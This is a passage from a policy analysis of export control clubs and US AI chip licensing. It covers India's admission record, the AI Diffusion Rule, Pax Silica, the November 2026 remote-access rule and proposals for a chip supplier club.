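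Companies in other member states also attracted attention. The State Department named companies in Turkey, a founding member of Wassenaar, and the Atlantic Council lists Switzerland among the countries where the Treasury found procurement networks. China and the United Arab Emirates, which are outside Wassenaar, appeared as well. Neither membership nor its length distinguished the countries that supplied Russia from those that did not. Whether a country had joined the Western sanctions is a better guide to where the trade went, and India and Turkey had both stayed out of them.

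The American measures targeted companies and left India in Country Group A:5. The United States could have moved India to a less favoured group with a new rule. Its partners in Wassenaar had no equivalent power, since expelling a member would presumably require consensus, which either India or Russia could block.

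## Pax Silica and US chip licensing: what importing states have been offered

The servers that Shreya sent to Russia contained American-designed chips, and the US government decides almost alone who may buy such chips, under export rules that it rewrote in January 2025 and again in November 2026. No supplier club for AI chips exists. The closest equivalents are a 2023 understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on the machines that make advanced chips, and Pax Silica, a US-led group that has issued declarations on AI supply chains since December 2025. Neither grants or refuses chip licences.

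### The equipment understanding of 2023

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. American companies sell many of these machines, but not all. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon make other equipment that Chinese factories wanted. If American companies alone stopped selling, Chinese buyers could turn to Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

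All three governments belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, where they would normally have settled this, but Russia could have vetoed any addition to the Arrangement's lists. A new entry would also have achieved less than the Americans wanted, because each member could have kept selling to China.

The United States therefore negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, the two governments whose companies mattered. They reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its national control list that July, and in September the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines. Neither country's rules named China. The United States then tightened its equipment controls in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes this as an apparent attempt to match the Japanese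 and Dutch restrictions.

The three governments had coordinated their national policies without common guidelines or a way for a fourth state to apply to join. The arrangement could work because so few countries make the equipment, but it offered nothing to countries that only import chips.

The United States needs partners less for controlling the chips themselves. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, but under the American "foreign direct product" rule, a chip made abroad with American technology can still need an American licence. The rule still covers the chip after a foreign company builds it into a server. American officials can therefore decide on a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia without a vote by either government.

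### The AI Diffusion Rule, a ladder that nobody climbed

In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, the Commerce Department tried to set terms for every importing country at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

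| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 close partners, among them Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No quota for companies based there |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, the UAE, Poland and Switzerland | Licences likely up to a national quota, equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years |
| Bottom | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Licences almost always refused |

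A middle-tier country could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. A company in such a country could also ask the bureau to vet its data centres and, once approved, buy up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s over two years. Small buyers could order about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of the national quota. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarised the aim as giving access to countries and companies "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

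This resembled graduation, since a state could earn better terms by adopting controls. But the United States alone set the tiers, and a middle-tier country had no say in what the next country would have to do.

The AI Diffusion Rule put India in the middle tier even though India had joined three export control clubs and held Country Group A:5 status. Membership of a fourth club would probably not have helped. Poland, Switzerland and Portugal belong to all four and were also in the middle tier, and Taiwan was in the top tier without belonging to any. Only 17 of the 37 countries then in A:5 were in the top tier. The rule would have made India's position worse, because exporters had needed no licence to send advanced chips there under the earlier chip controls.

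Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The quotas never limited a sale. The administration promised a replacement, but for eighteen months companies could not be sure which parts of the old framework still applied.

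### Pax Silica's two declarations

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* says it was originally meant to secure supplies of silicon and the other minerals that chips and AI depend on. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration with the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed in January 2026, and India on 20 February.

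The same ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. Tulsa Today printed it in full, along with the accompanying statement. The signatories declare a "common understanding" of the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure they ought to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need and that would give a hostile government a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, telecommunications, energy networks and digital platforms. The text calls AI "super intelligence", the US government's term since an executive order by President Trump, and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

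The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The accompanying statement proposes five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation;
- the use of AI in key sectors;
- cooperation across the AI supply chain;
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs;
- AI security and resilience.

None of this obliges a government to do anything specific. The signatories affirm that protecting these technologies is "a shared endeavor", but they do not promise to control any particular item, refuse any buyer or consult one another before a sale. The closest they come to export controls is a passage, carried over from the December declaration, on cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", which leaves each government with its own policy. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* reported that the signatories had agreed to share a list of high-priority technologies, but the published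 text contains broad definitions and no list.

Pax Silica's members could still use one of the working groups to write a control list like those of the supplier clubs. Under the published text, signing lets a state attend meetings but gives it no access to chips and no say in any country's licensing, including the US licensing that governs its own purchases.

Judging by its signatories, the group is also far from being a supplier club for chips. The Netherlands, home to the most important maker of lithography machines, and Taiwan, home to the most important maker of advanced chips, did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. The United States and Japan, the other two governments in the equipment understanding with the Netherlands, did sign. Several other signatories, including India, Qatar and the UAE, matter to the AI chip trade mainly as buyers.

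### The chip rule of November 2026

The American government announced its new chip rule on 15 November, the day of the San Francisco meeting, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule went on public display the next day and took effect on 19 November. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its tiers, quotas and control on model weights, and replaced them with narrower controls aimed mainly at China.

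The United States still restricted some models after it removed the control on weights. In June 2026 an order cut off foreign access to two models made by the American company Anthropic.

#### Renting chips from a distance

Earlier American rules barred the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere, but those companies could still rent time on chips in someone else's data centre abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. These figures are rough because such capacity is hard to measure from outside.

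The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

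The rule contains several provisions against evasion. Officials add together the capacity of data centres that are linked to share work, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer across several sites. The rule may also require a licence when the customer is, for example, a Malaysian company that trains models for a Chinese one. An exporter must obtain records of how a data centre checks who owns and controls its customers, and treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign. An operator that begins to serve Chinese customers after the chips arrive needs permission at that point. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), an operator that was already serving them before the rule has until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, or it may face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or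 content to shoppers and social media users.

#### Licences for Singapore and four other countries

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

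Officials will decide these applications case by case. According to the National Law Review (2026), they will consider the effect on American security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well it works with the bureau on enforcement. The clubs ask applicants much the same about their laws, but a country that satisfies a club becomes a member, while one that satisfies American officials gets, at best, a better chance that each shipment will be approved.

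The requirement does not apply to a buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent diversion, because American officials can enforce the rules against an American parent company much more easily. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage in a Pax Silica partner's own market.

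In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said that the four Southeast Asian countries had served as hubs for chips going to China or rented by Chinese AI companies. The Singapore data centre company Megaspeed is suspected of helping to divert chips, and the White House had said that a model for the Chinese company Moonshot was trained on servers in Thailand. Fedasiuk called Brazil "the outlier" and suggested that its weak rules on disclosing company ownership might be the reason.

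He also pointed out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Nvidia reports sales by billing location. The company has said that customers use Singapore to centralise invoices and that it ships very few of the chips there.

Membership in the MTCR and the NSG since the mid-1990s did not protect Brazil, and signing both Pax Silica declarations did not protect Singapore.

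#### The UAE's promotion

The UAE also needs licences for advanced chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists this requirement among the new ones, while A&O Shearman traces it more precisely to a separate rule of July 2026. The requirement is older than that rule, though, because earlier chip controls already covered the UAE.

The July rule moved the UAE from two restrictive D groups to Country Group A:5, which India joined in 2018. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its commitment to prevent diversion. Unlike India, the UAE belonged to none of the export control clubs.

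Even after the promotion, access to chips depends on the buyer. The UAE's government agencies can buy them without a licence, as can eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. So can G42, the leading Emirati AI company, and its subsidiary Core42, but their permission lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). By then they must either become "U.S. companies" or win individual approval. Other Emirati companies need a licence, and the bureau will review their applications with a presumption of approval. The UAE also received a limited version of the STA licence exception, the main benefit of A:5, and only approved buyers can use it.

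#### The test for chip designers

The last part of the rule concerns countries that design chips. Most designers have no factory and pay a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make their chips. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made chips for a customer that apparently passed them to Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then tightened the checks on foundries and chip packaging companies. A foundry now has to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data centre chip unless it can show otherwise, and the simplest way to do that is to show that it knows and trusts the designer.

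The bureau recognises two kinds of trusted designer. "Approved" designers have applied to the bureau and passed its checks. "Authorised" designers face an easier test but must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5. Under the November rule, a foundry needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips to any other designer. Holland & Knight warns that companies headquartered in Israel, which is in neither group, "will therefore immediately experience disruption" unless the bureau has already approved them.

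Israel has a large chip design industry and was one of the first countries to sign Pax Silica. The chip licensing test leaves it out because the test relies on Country Groups that the United States drew up for other purposes, such as A:1 for Wassenaar members. Israel follows several of the export control clubs' guidelines but belongs to none of the clubs. This is an unusual case in which club membership affects chip licensing, though only through the Country Groups.

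The rules treat the nine foreign signatories of the San Francisco Declaration in several different ways.

| Signatory | Licence needed to send advanced chips there? | Can its designers be "authorised"? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Britain, Japan, South Korea | No | Yes |
| India | No | Yes |
| Israel | No | No |
| Qatar | Yes, normally approved | No |
| Singapore | Yes, decided case by case; American-owned buyers exempt | No |
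| UAE | Yes, normally approved; listed buyers exempt | Apparently, as an A:5 country |

The table leaves out the limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which applies to all nine.

### India's position under the rule

India is not one of the five named countries, and it is not in the D groups covered by the older chip licence requirement. An exporter can therefore send advanced chips to an Indian buyer without a licence, unless the buyer or the use is itself restricted. There is no national quota. India's chip designers can qualify as authorised because India is in group A:5.

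This is much better than the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, but India's memberships and status did not change between the two rules, so they don't explain the improvement. The Trump administration replaced a system that restricted all but a few countries with one that mainly restricts countries where it has found chips leaking to China. Pax Silica also explains little of the improvement, since Singapore signed before India did. The clubs may have helped India with the designer test, but at most indirectly.

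Fedasiuk gave a less flattering reason for India's absence from the list. He thought, from what Americans had observed so far, that the concern with India was whether its electricity grid could support large data centres at all, "rather than transshipment". His explanation overlooks the servers traced from Shreya to Russia in 2024, which would have held about ten times as many H100s as the new rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. India's absence from the list suggests that the bureau was looking for leaks to China in particular.

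India's position could change quickly, because the commerce secretary can add a country to the list. According to the rule's summary, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new chip licences or "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". For India, a downgrade would presumably mean losing A:5. In 2024 India responded to American sanctions by saying that its companies had broken no Indian law. That response would carry little weight under this rule, because American officials would be judging whether India's own law and enforcement were good enough.

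Indian data centres also have to check who their customers are. Fedasiuk expected this to be a small burden, since it could be "as simple as collecting basic know-your-customer information". The law firms describe a more demanding requirement, under which an operator must be able to show whether Chinese or other embargoed owners control a customer, directly or indirectly, and must keep checking after the chips arrive. Large operators already do much of this for banks and other regulators, but a new Indian company would find it harder.

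### Whether the rules fit the partnership

American officials see no conflict between the declaration and the rule. They say the rule keeps China from getting around existing restrictions, and that the United States remains "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". The declaration rests on the similar idea that each participant is safer when all are vigilant. By this reasoning, a partner that wants American chips has an interest in showing that they will not end up in China.

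The new rule sets no limit on how many chips a trusted country may buy, and it spares most of the world the licences that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required. The UAE's promotion shows that a government can improve its terms by committing to prevent chip diversion. If the United States had ignored the renting of chips through Southeast Asia, Congress might well have imposed blunter restrictions.

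The partners' objection is that they have received little in return for signing. Hindustan Times wrote that the "true test" of the San Francisco Declaration would be whether it changed how partners get chips, critical minerals and energy infrastructure. It has not changed how they get chips so far, and the rule released alongside it made Singapore's access worse. Partners can also point to American policy towards China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the United States would consider licences for China for the Nvidia H200 and similar chips case by case. Singapore's buyers now face a case-by-case review as well. The United States still presumes that it will refuse China the most powerful chips, but its stated policy on the H200 is much the same for Singapore,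 a partner, as for China, a rival.

Some American lawyers doubt that the bureau has the authority to control rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier official advice that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it believed it needed one. The press release describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. If a court struck down the controls on renting, the licences for the five countries would be more likely to survive, because they cover ordinary shipments of goods.

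A more immediate worry for foreign data centre operators, such as those in Singapore or Malaysia, is that they could face penalties for contracts they signed when official advice appeared to allow them. The bureau claims in the rule's preamble that an older control on chips "for" Chinese companies had always covered some rented capacity, such as a data centre where one Chinese customer used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that read that control more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier deals contestable.

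The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration can submit them, as can any company or member of the public. A signatory can also raise the matter privately with American officials, as the UAE evidently did before its promotion. Neither Pax Silica declaration gives signatories a more formal way to object.

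## What decided admission, and whether chip importers could follow

The governments that signed the Pax Silica declarations can comment on American chip rules, as anyone can, but they cannot vote on them. A supplier club for AI chips could give importing states a vote if its founders admitted them. The record of India and the other former target states is the best evidence of what founders want from new members.

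The table lists thirteen bids. The last column shows how many years before the result the applicant first promised to follow the club's rules or to end the programme that members objected to.

| Applicant and club | Result | Gave up | Could supply | Main sponsor | Rival with a vote | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, MTCR | Admitted 1993 | Condor II missile | Missile engines | United States | Britain | 2 |
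| South Africa, MTCR | Admitted 1995 | Long-range missiles, space launcher | Rockets and motors | United States | None | 2 |
| Brazil, MTCR | Admitted 1995 | SS missile projects | Rockets, launcher parts | United States | Argentina | 2 |
| Ukraine, MTCR | Admitted 1998 | Turbine sale to Iran | Missiles, space launchers | United States | Russia | 4 |
| South Korea, MTCR | Admitted 2001 | Missiles above 300 km, until 2012 | Short-range missiles | United States | None | 5 |
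| China, NSG | Admitted 2004 | Nothing | Reactors | United States | United States | Under 1 |
| China, MTCR | Not admitted 2004 | Nothing | Missiles | Russia, by 2008 | United States | 13 |
| Estonia and Latvia, MTCR | Not admitted 2015 | Had nothing to give up | Very little | Other EU members | Russia | Unknown |
| India, MTCR | Refused 2015, admitted 2016 | Nothing | Missiles, space launchers | United States, France | Italy, until May 2016 | 11 |
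| India, Wassenaar | Admitted 2017 | Nothing | Arms, industrial goods | France, Japan | None | 7 |
| India, Australia Group | Admitted 2018 | Nothing | Chemicals | Germany, United States | None | 7 |
| India, NSG | Not admitted since 2016 | Nothing after 2008 | Reactors, nuclear equipment | United States, France, Russia | China | 21 so far |
| Pakistan, NSG | Not admitted since 2016 | Nothing | Enrichment technology | China | None | 10 so far |

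Four of the counts start from a different event. South Korea's starts with the talks on its missile limits, China's NSG count with its application, and India's counts for Wassenaar and the Australia Group with the American promise of support in 2010. The counts leave out China and Wassenaar because the sources disagree on whether China applied. SIPRI lists an application in the 2000s, while The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) quotes a diplomatic source in Vienna who said that China had "never actually applied".

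### Four explanations for who got in

Conduct alone does not explain which countries the clubs admitted, although their published criteria suggest that it should. A bad record did hurt China at the MTCR and Pakistan at the NSG. But the NSG admitted China in 2004, when American officials were still worried about its nuclear dealings, and Estonia and Latvia remain outside the MTCR even though they pledged to follow its guidelines. The MTCR refused India in October 2015 and admitted it eight months later, though India's record had not changed.

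A country's conduct may matter more after it has joined its first club. *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024) quotes an official of an NSG government who said that inside the other three clubs "India has been difficult", but gave no details because the clubs' discussions are confidential. Hibbs adds that Western governments which had supported India's entry to the MTCR criticised the longer-range BrahMos missile that India developed with Russia after joining. One unnamed official is thin evidence, but Hibbs also heard from participants that several important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific do not want to admit India now, though some of them support it officially. If so, China is less isolated in opposing India's admission than India has claimed.

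Supply capacity explains why the MTCR admitted India before Estonia, but not why it has kept out China, a much larger missile exporter, or why the NSG has kept out India. SIPRI also names Israel as a major missile producer and exporter that does not participate in the MTCR.

Every applicant that got in had American support, so a powerful sponsor looks close to essential. But it was not sufficient, since the United States backed India at Rotterdam in 2015 and at Seoul in 2016, and India failed both times. Sponsors also differ in how hard they try. In 2008 the United States put direct pressure on reluctant governments to approve the nuclear waiver. American officials told Hibbs that India's interest in early NSG admission faded between 2017 and 2021, and that India did not strongly press the Biden administration to revive the bid.

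The absence of a rival among existing members fits India's four results best. India joined three clubs that do not include China and failed to join the one that does. This explanation works less well for earlier cases. Britain fought Argentina in 1982 but accepted it into the MTCR in 1993, and Russia let Ukraine join in 1998. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the NSG, and Hibbs (2017) argues in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* that members' rivalries affect its decisions today in a way they did not during the Cold War. A rival's vote seems to matter when the rivalry is active and the rival can block admission with few consequences.

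Chile fits none of the four explanations well. It belongs to the NPT, has no known enemy in Wassenaar and has waited since 2015.

Political scientists have found a similar pattern in other organisations. *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis 2025) argues that states get in more by aligning with powerful members than by meeting technical qualifications. Davis's book *Discriminatory Clubs* includes a study, written with Tyler Pratt, of more than 200 international economic organisations between 1949 and 2014, which found evidence of geopolitical alignment in 44 per cent of membership decisions. Economic organisations are not export control clubs, and the finding leaves more than half of the decisions unexplained. Carnegie's review of the book, *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, examines a tension that leading states may face between keeping rivals out for security reasons and letting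 them in. The United States did both with China in 2004, in two different clubs.

Having a sponsor and facing no unresolved objection together account for every result in the table. This explanation is partly circular, because outsiders often learn of an objection only when a bid fails. It is still useful to ask in advance whether an applicant could settle its dispute with a member. India could settle its dispute with Italy by letting one man go home, but it has no similar way to end its rivalry with China. An applicant can also choose where to apply first. According to The Strategist's *India's quest to normalise its nuclear status*, India initially wanted to enter all four clubs as a package but later gave that up.

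### The arithmetic of consensus

Consensus gets harder to reach as a club grows, even when no member is hostile. If each member objects to an applicant with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* members objects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Members with a vote | Each objects 1% of the time | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, the number of Pax Silica signatories before India | 91% | 83% | 63% |
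| 34, the MTCR when India applied | 71% | 50% | 17% |
| 48, the NSG | 62% | 38% | 9% |

If any member of a 48-member club can block admission, an applicant would fail more often than not even if each member independently objected to only 2 per cent of applicants.

Governments often act in blocs, so their objections are correlated and a club has fewer independent votes than members. If each of the NSG's 48 members independently had a 2 per cent chance of objecting, an applicant would have a 38 per cent chance of admission. If the members instead formed 12 blocs that always agreed internally, each with a 2 per cent chance of objecting, the applicant's chance would rise to 78 per cent. This is roughly what happened in 2008, when the last governments opposing India's waiver gave way together.

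Objections also persist from year to year, as China's objection to India in the NSG did. If the NSG had decided on India independently each year, with a 38 per cent chance of admission each time, ten failures in a row would have had a probability below 1 per cent. An applicant with a determined opponent therefore gains little from reapplying, but one that met a temporary objection, as India did in Rotterdam, may succeed within months.

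Each new member also adds a vote. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of blocking an applicant, a 35th member lowers the next applicant's chance of admission by only one percentage point. The drop is much larger if the new member is hostile to that applicant. Hibbs notes that the NSG's members could in theory agree to bar India, once inside, from voting against Pakistan, but that this would weaken the consensus rule.

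The founders of a chip club could choose a different rule. Under a two-thirds rule, 17 of the NSG's 48 members would have had to oppose India to keep it out. The highest count of doubters in Seoul was 18, but that included governments that had stayed silent, so India would probably have got in.

### Proposals for a chip club

Several writers have proposed groups that would tie access to chips to a country's behaviour. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international body to certify countries. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a wider bargain led by the United States and its allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) called for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. Two plans from 2026 are narrower. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* described a "CoCom 2.0" for chipmaking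 machines, named after the Cold War committee. Kilcrease and Gertz, of the Center for a New American Security, suggested a club for older types of chip.

| Proposal | Members | What an importer would get | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification, Trager and colleagues | Any state that meets the standards | Access to AI markets, possibly chips; help with monitoring | License large AI models, AI companies and data centres; enforce trade limits on uncertified states |
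| Chips for Peace, O'Keefe | Most states that accept the terms | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | Regulate the most advanced AI; help keep chips from non-members |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States with certified AI regulation | Permission to import advanced chips | Have its AI regulation certified |
| CoCom 2.0, Just Security | Six suppliers at first | Nothing directly | Live with controls that others set |
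| Club for older chips, Kilcrease and Gertz | States that accept a common trade policy | Better access to members' markets for its own chips | Limit sensitive uses of Chinese chips; disclose subsidies |

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would examine governments, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national air safety regulators. A government would have to license data centres above a threshold of, for example, 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would account for every chip they bought, protect the AI models they stored and report customers who trained the most advanced models. A small state could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. Certified states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. In the strictest version, a government that stopped enforcing these trade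 restrictions would lose its certificate. An importer would probably need certification to buy chips, but could meet every standard and still be refused.

O'Keefe's proposal would give importers more. States that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits through subsidised models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash, and the recipients would say what help they wanted. The group he proposes could begin as a version of COCOM, with procedures to restrain its more powerful members. Experts and other members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to hardware. O'Keefe admits that nobody yet knows what fair benefit-sharing would look like, and he warns that a country could take the shared computing power and AI models and then defect.

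The plans of 2026 leave importers out or treat them mainly as markets. The six founders proposed in Just Security are the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which supply chips or the equipment to make them. Two bills that a House committee advanced in April 2026 would support such a club. The STRIDE Act would require the State Department to seek common controls with allies. The *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which starts from the finding that adversaries exploit gaps in existing controls, would extend American rules to the equipment exports of allies that did not match those rules within 240 days.

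Even suppliers resist this. The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act as an infringement of its sovereignty. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* states that Japan and the Netherlands cannot impose controls beyond Wassenaar's on their own. That is hard to reconcile with the national controls both adopted in 2023, but both governments prefer to act with others.

SIPRI sees little support for replacing the existing clubs. All of these proposals need American participation, but SIPRI reports that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments. The current administration has preferred to bargain with buyers one at a time. In March 2026 it was considering a rule that would have tied the largest chip purchases to investment in American data centres. 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be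 seismic change* reported that these buyers might also have had to accept inspections. According to Fudan University, the administration withdrew the draft before issuing it.

The EU has also relied on a bilateral arrangement for its chip supply. It agreed to join Pax Silica, but Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reports that it did so on the understanding that a separate EU-US statement already guaranteed its access to advanced chips. Joining does not change the EU's own export controls.

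### Should importers be admitted?

The case for admitting chip importers begins with India's experience. When India was outside the clubs, it regarded their rules as those of a cartel. As it saw a chance of joining, it copied their control lists into its own law and took on policing its exporters. If chip importers did the same, American officials would have less enforcement to do abroad, and the importers might accept rules more readily if they had helped write them. There are also serious arguments against admitting importers, and India's record supports some of them.

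#### Importers have little to withhold

The clubs wanted India as a member partly because it could sell missiles and nuclear equipment to anyone if it stayed outside. A country that only buys AI chips does not pose that risk.

Some importers have something they could withhold. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* lists Australia's minerals, India's engineers and Singapore's position as a hub, and says at least three members have pledged money from their sovereign wealth funds. Bhandari (2026) notes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that Indian companies are among the ten largest suppliers of the backup power systems and switchgear that big data centres use. Gulf states have cheap energy, and Malaysia packages and tests chips for foreign companies. Jacob Helberg, the American official who launched Pax Silica, calls it a "coalition of capabilities", according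 to The Tech Capital's *Qatar, UAE to join Pax Silica*.

A country can undermine chip controls by re-exporting chips or renting out computing power. Minerals, money and electricity help it bargain for chips but do not create that danger. A Malaysian data centre that serves Chinese customers is in effect exporting computing power, and the American rule of November 2026 treats it much that way. Countries that host large data centres or re-export chips are therefore potential suppliers, and a chip club would have the same reason to admit them as the older clubs had to admit India. Importers that use a few thousand chips at home have a much weaker claim to admission.

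#### Entrants may leak or block

India's record gives some support to both fears. An Indian company shipped servers with Nvidia chips to Russia while India was a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the Indian government replied that no Indian law had been broken. Russia has used its own Wassenaar membership to keep new items off the control lists. Members of a chip club would also have to share sensitive information, such as which buyers they had refused. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technical secrets.

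The founders could limit the damage by requiring members to control a listed chip within a fixed time and by letting the others suspend a member without its consent. Trager and colleagues list weighted voting and permanent board seats as ways to give some states more influence, and the IAEA reserves board places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Such rules would make the club harder to paralyse, but they would also make membership less attractive to importers.

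#### Leverage ends at admission

South Korea's missile limits were later loosened, and China kept selling reactors to Pakistan. Both cases suggest that a club should get its concessions before it votes on admission.

Chips give suppliers more lasting leverage than reactors do. A reactor runs for decades and its owner can stockpile fuel, as India arranged to do, while a data centre's owner has to keep buying new chips to stay competitive. The supplier can also cut off repairs and software. But suppliers keep this leverage only if members still need licences, and a government that has to ask permission for every large order may doubt the value of membership.

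#### A decade is too long to wait

India waited eleven years between its first promise and its first membership, which is several generations of AI hardware. Nvidia's H100 was still among the leading chips when servers containing it went from India to Russia in 2024. By March 2026, the abandoned American draft rule used the much newer GB300 as its unit of count.

India won its nuclear waiver after three years and easier American licensing after six, though other steps took eleven. Steps that depended on India and the United States alone moved faster than those that needed every member's consent. Chip importers would therefore do better to seek supply first and a vote later, as the UAE has done.

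Waiting for admission harms an importer if it builds its industry on chips it could lose in the meantime. Bhandari thinks the United States should assure its partners that it will not arbitrarily withdraw technology they have adopted. No club has given its members such a guarantee.

#### Those left out will resent it more

Promoting one country can make the rules look more arbitrary to the rest. South Asian Voices' *Nuclear Suppliers Group and Its Selective Membership Criteria* describes the NSG as "a cartel of 48 countries" with subjective criteria. Pakistan objected more strongly after India received its waiver. The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* notes that several African and Latin American countries have also asked for fairer access to civilian nuclear technology. It recommends transparent technical criteria.

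Published criteria would help, although the NSG's experience shows that governments judge each criterion by whom it lets in. A chip club would have one advantage over the NSG, because it could write its rules before anyone applied. The stakes are also higher, because a country the club rejects can buy Chinese chips instead. These are less capable but may be good enough for many uses, and each sale helps China build the independent industry that the controls are meant to slow.

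Members, however, may resent a club in which they have little influence. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that European supporters hoped to shape the rules from inside, while critics saw "a seat at a table Washington built and chairs". India's experience with the NSG supports the critics, at least on seats without votes, since India had a right to be consulted but was still subject to the 2011 rule on enrichment technology.

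### A staged route for the UAE

The UAE is a good test because the arguments on both sides are strong. It has money, energy and large data centre projects, and the United States has already moved it to Country Group A:5. But the United States has sanctioned trading companies there over goods for Russia, and Bhandari cites concern that the UAE increasingly works with China on AI. A staged route would let it earn more influence as it supplied more evidence.

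**Adherence.** The UAE would publish a promise to follow the club's guidelines. It would also write the club's chip list into Emirati law, covering re-exports and rented computing power as well as direct sales. Other governments could check the text of the law, how many licences the UAE had refused and whether it had prosecuted anyone. India aligned its controls with the NSG's within about a year of its first promise, but did not send its adherence letter in the proper form until 2016. The UAE's letter should therefore be public from the start.

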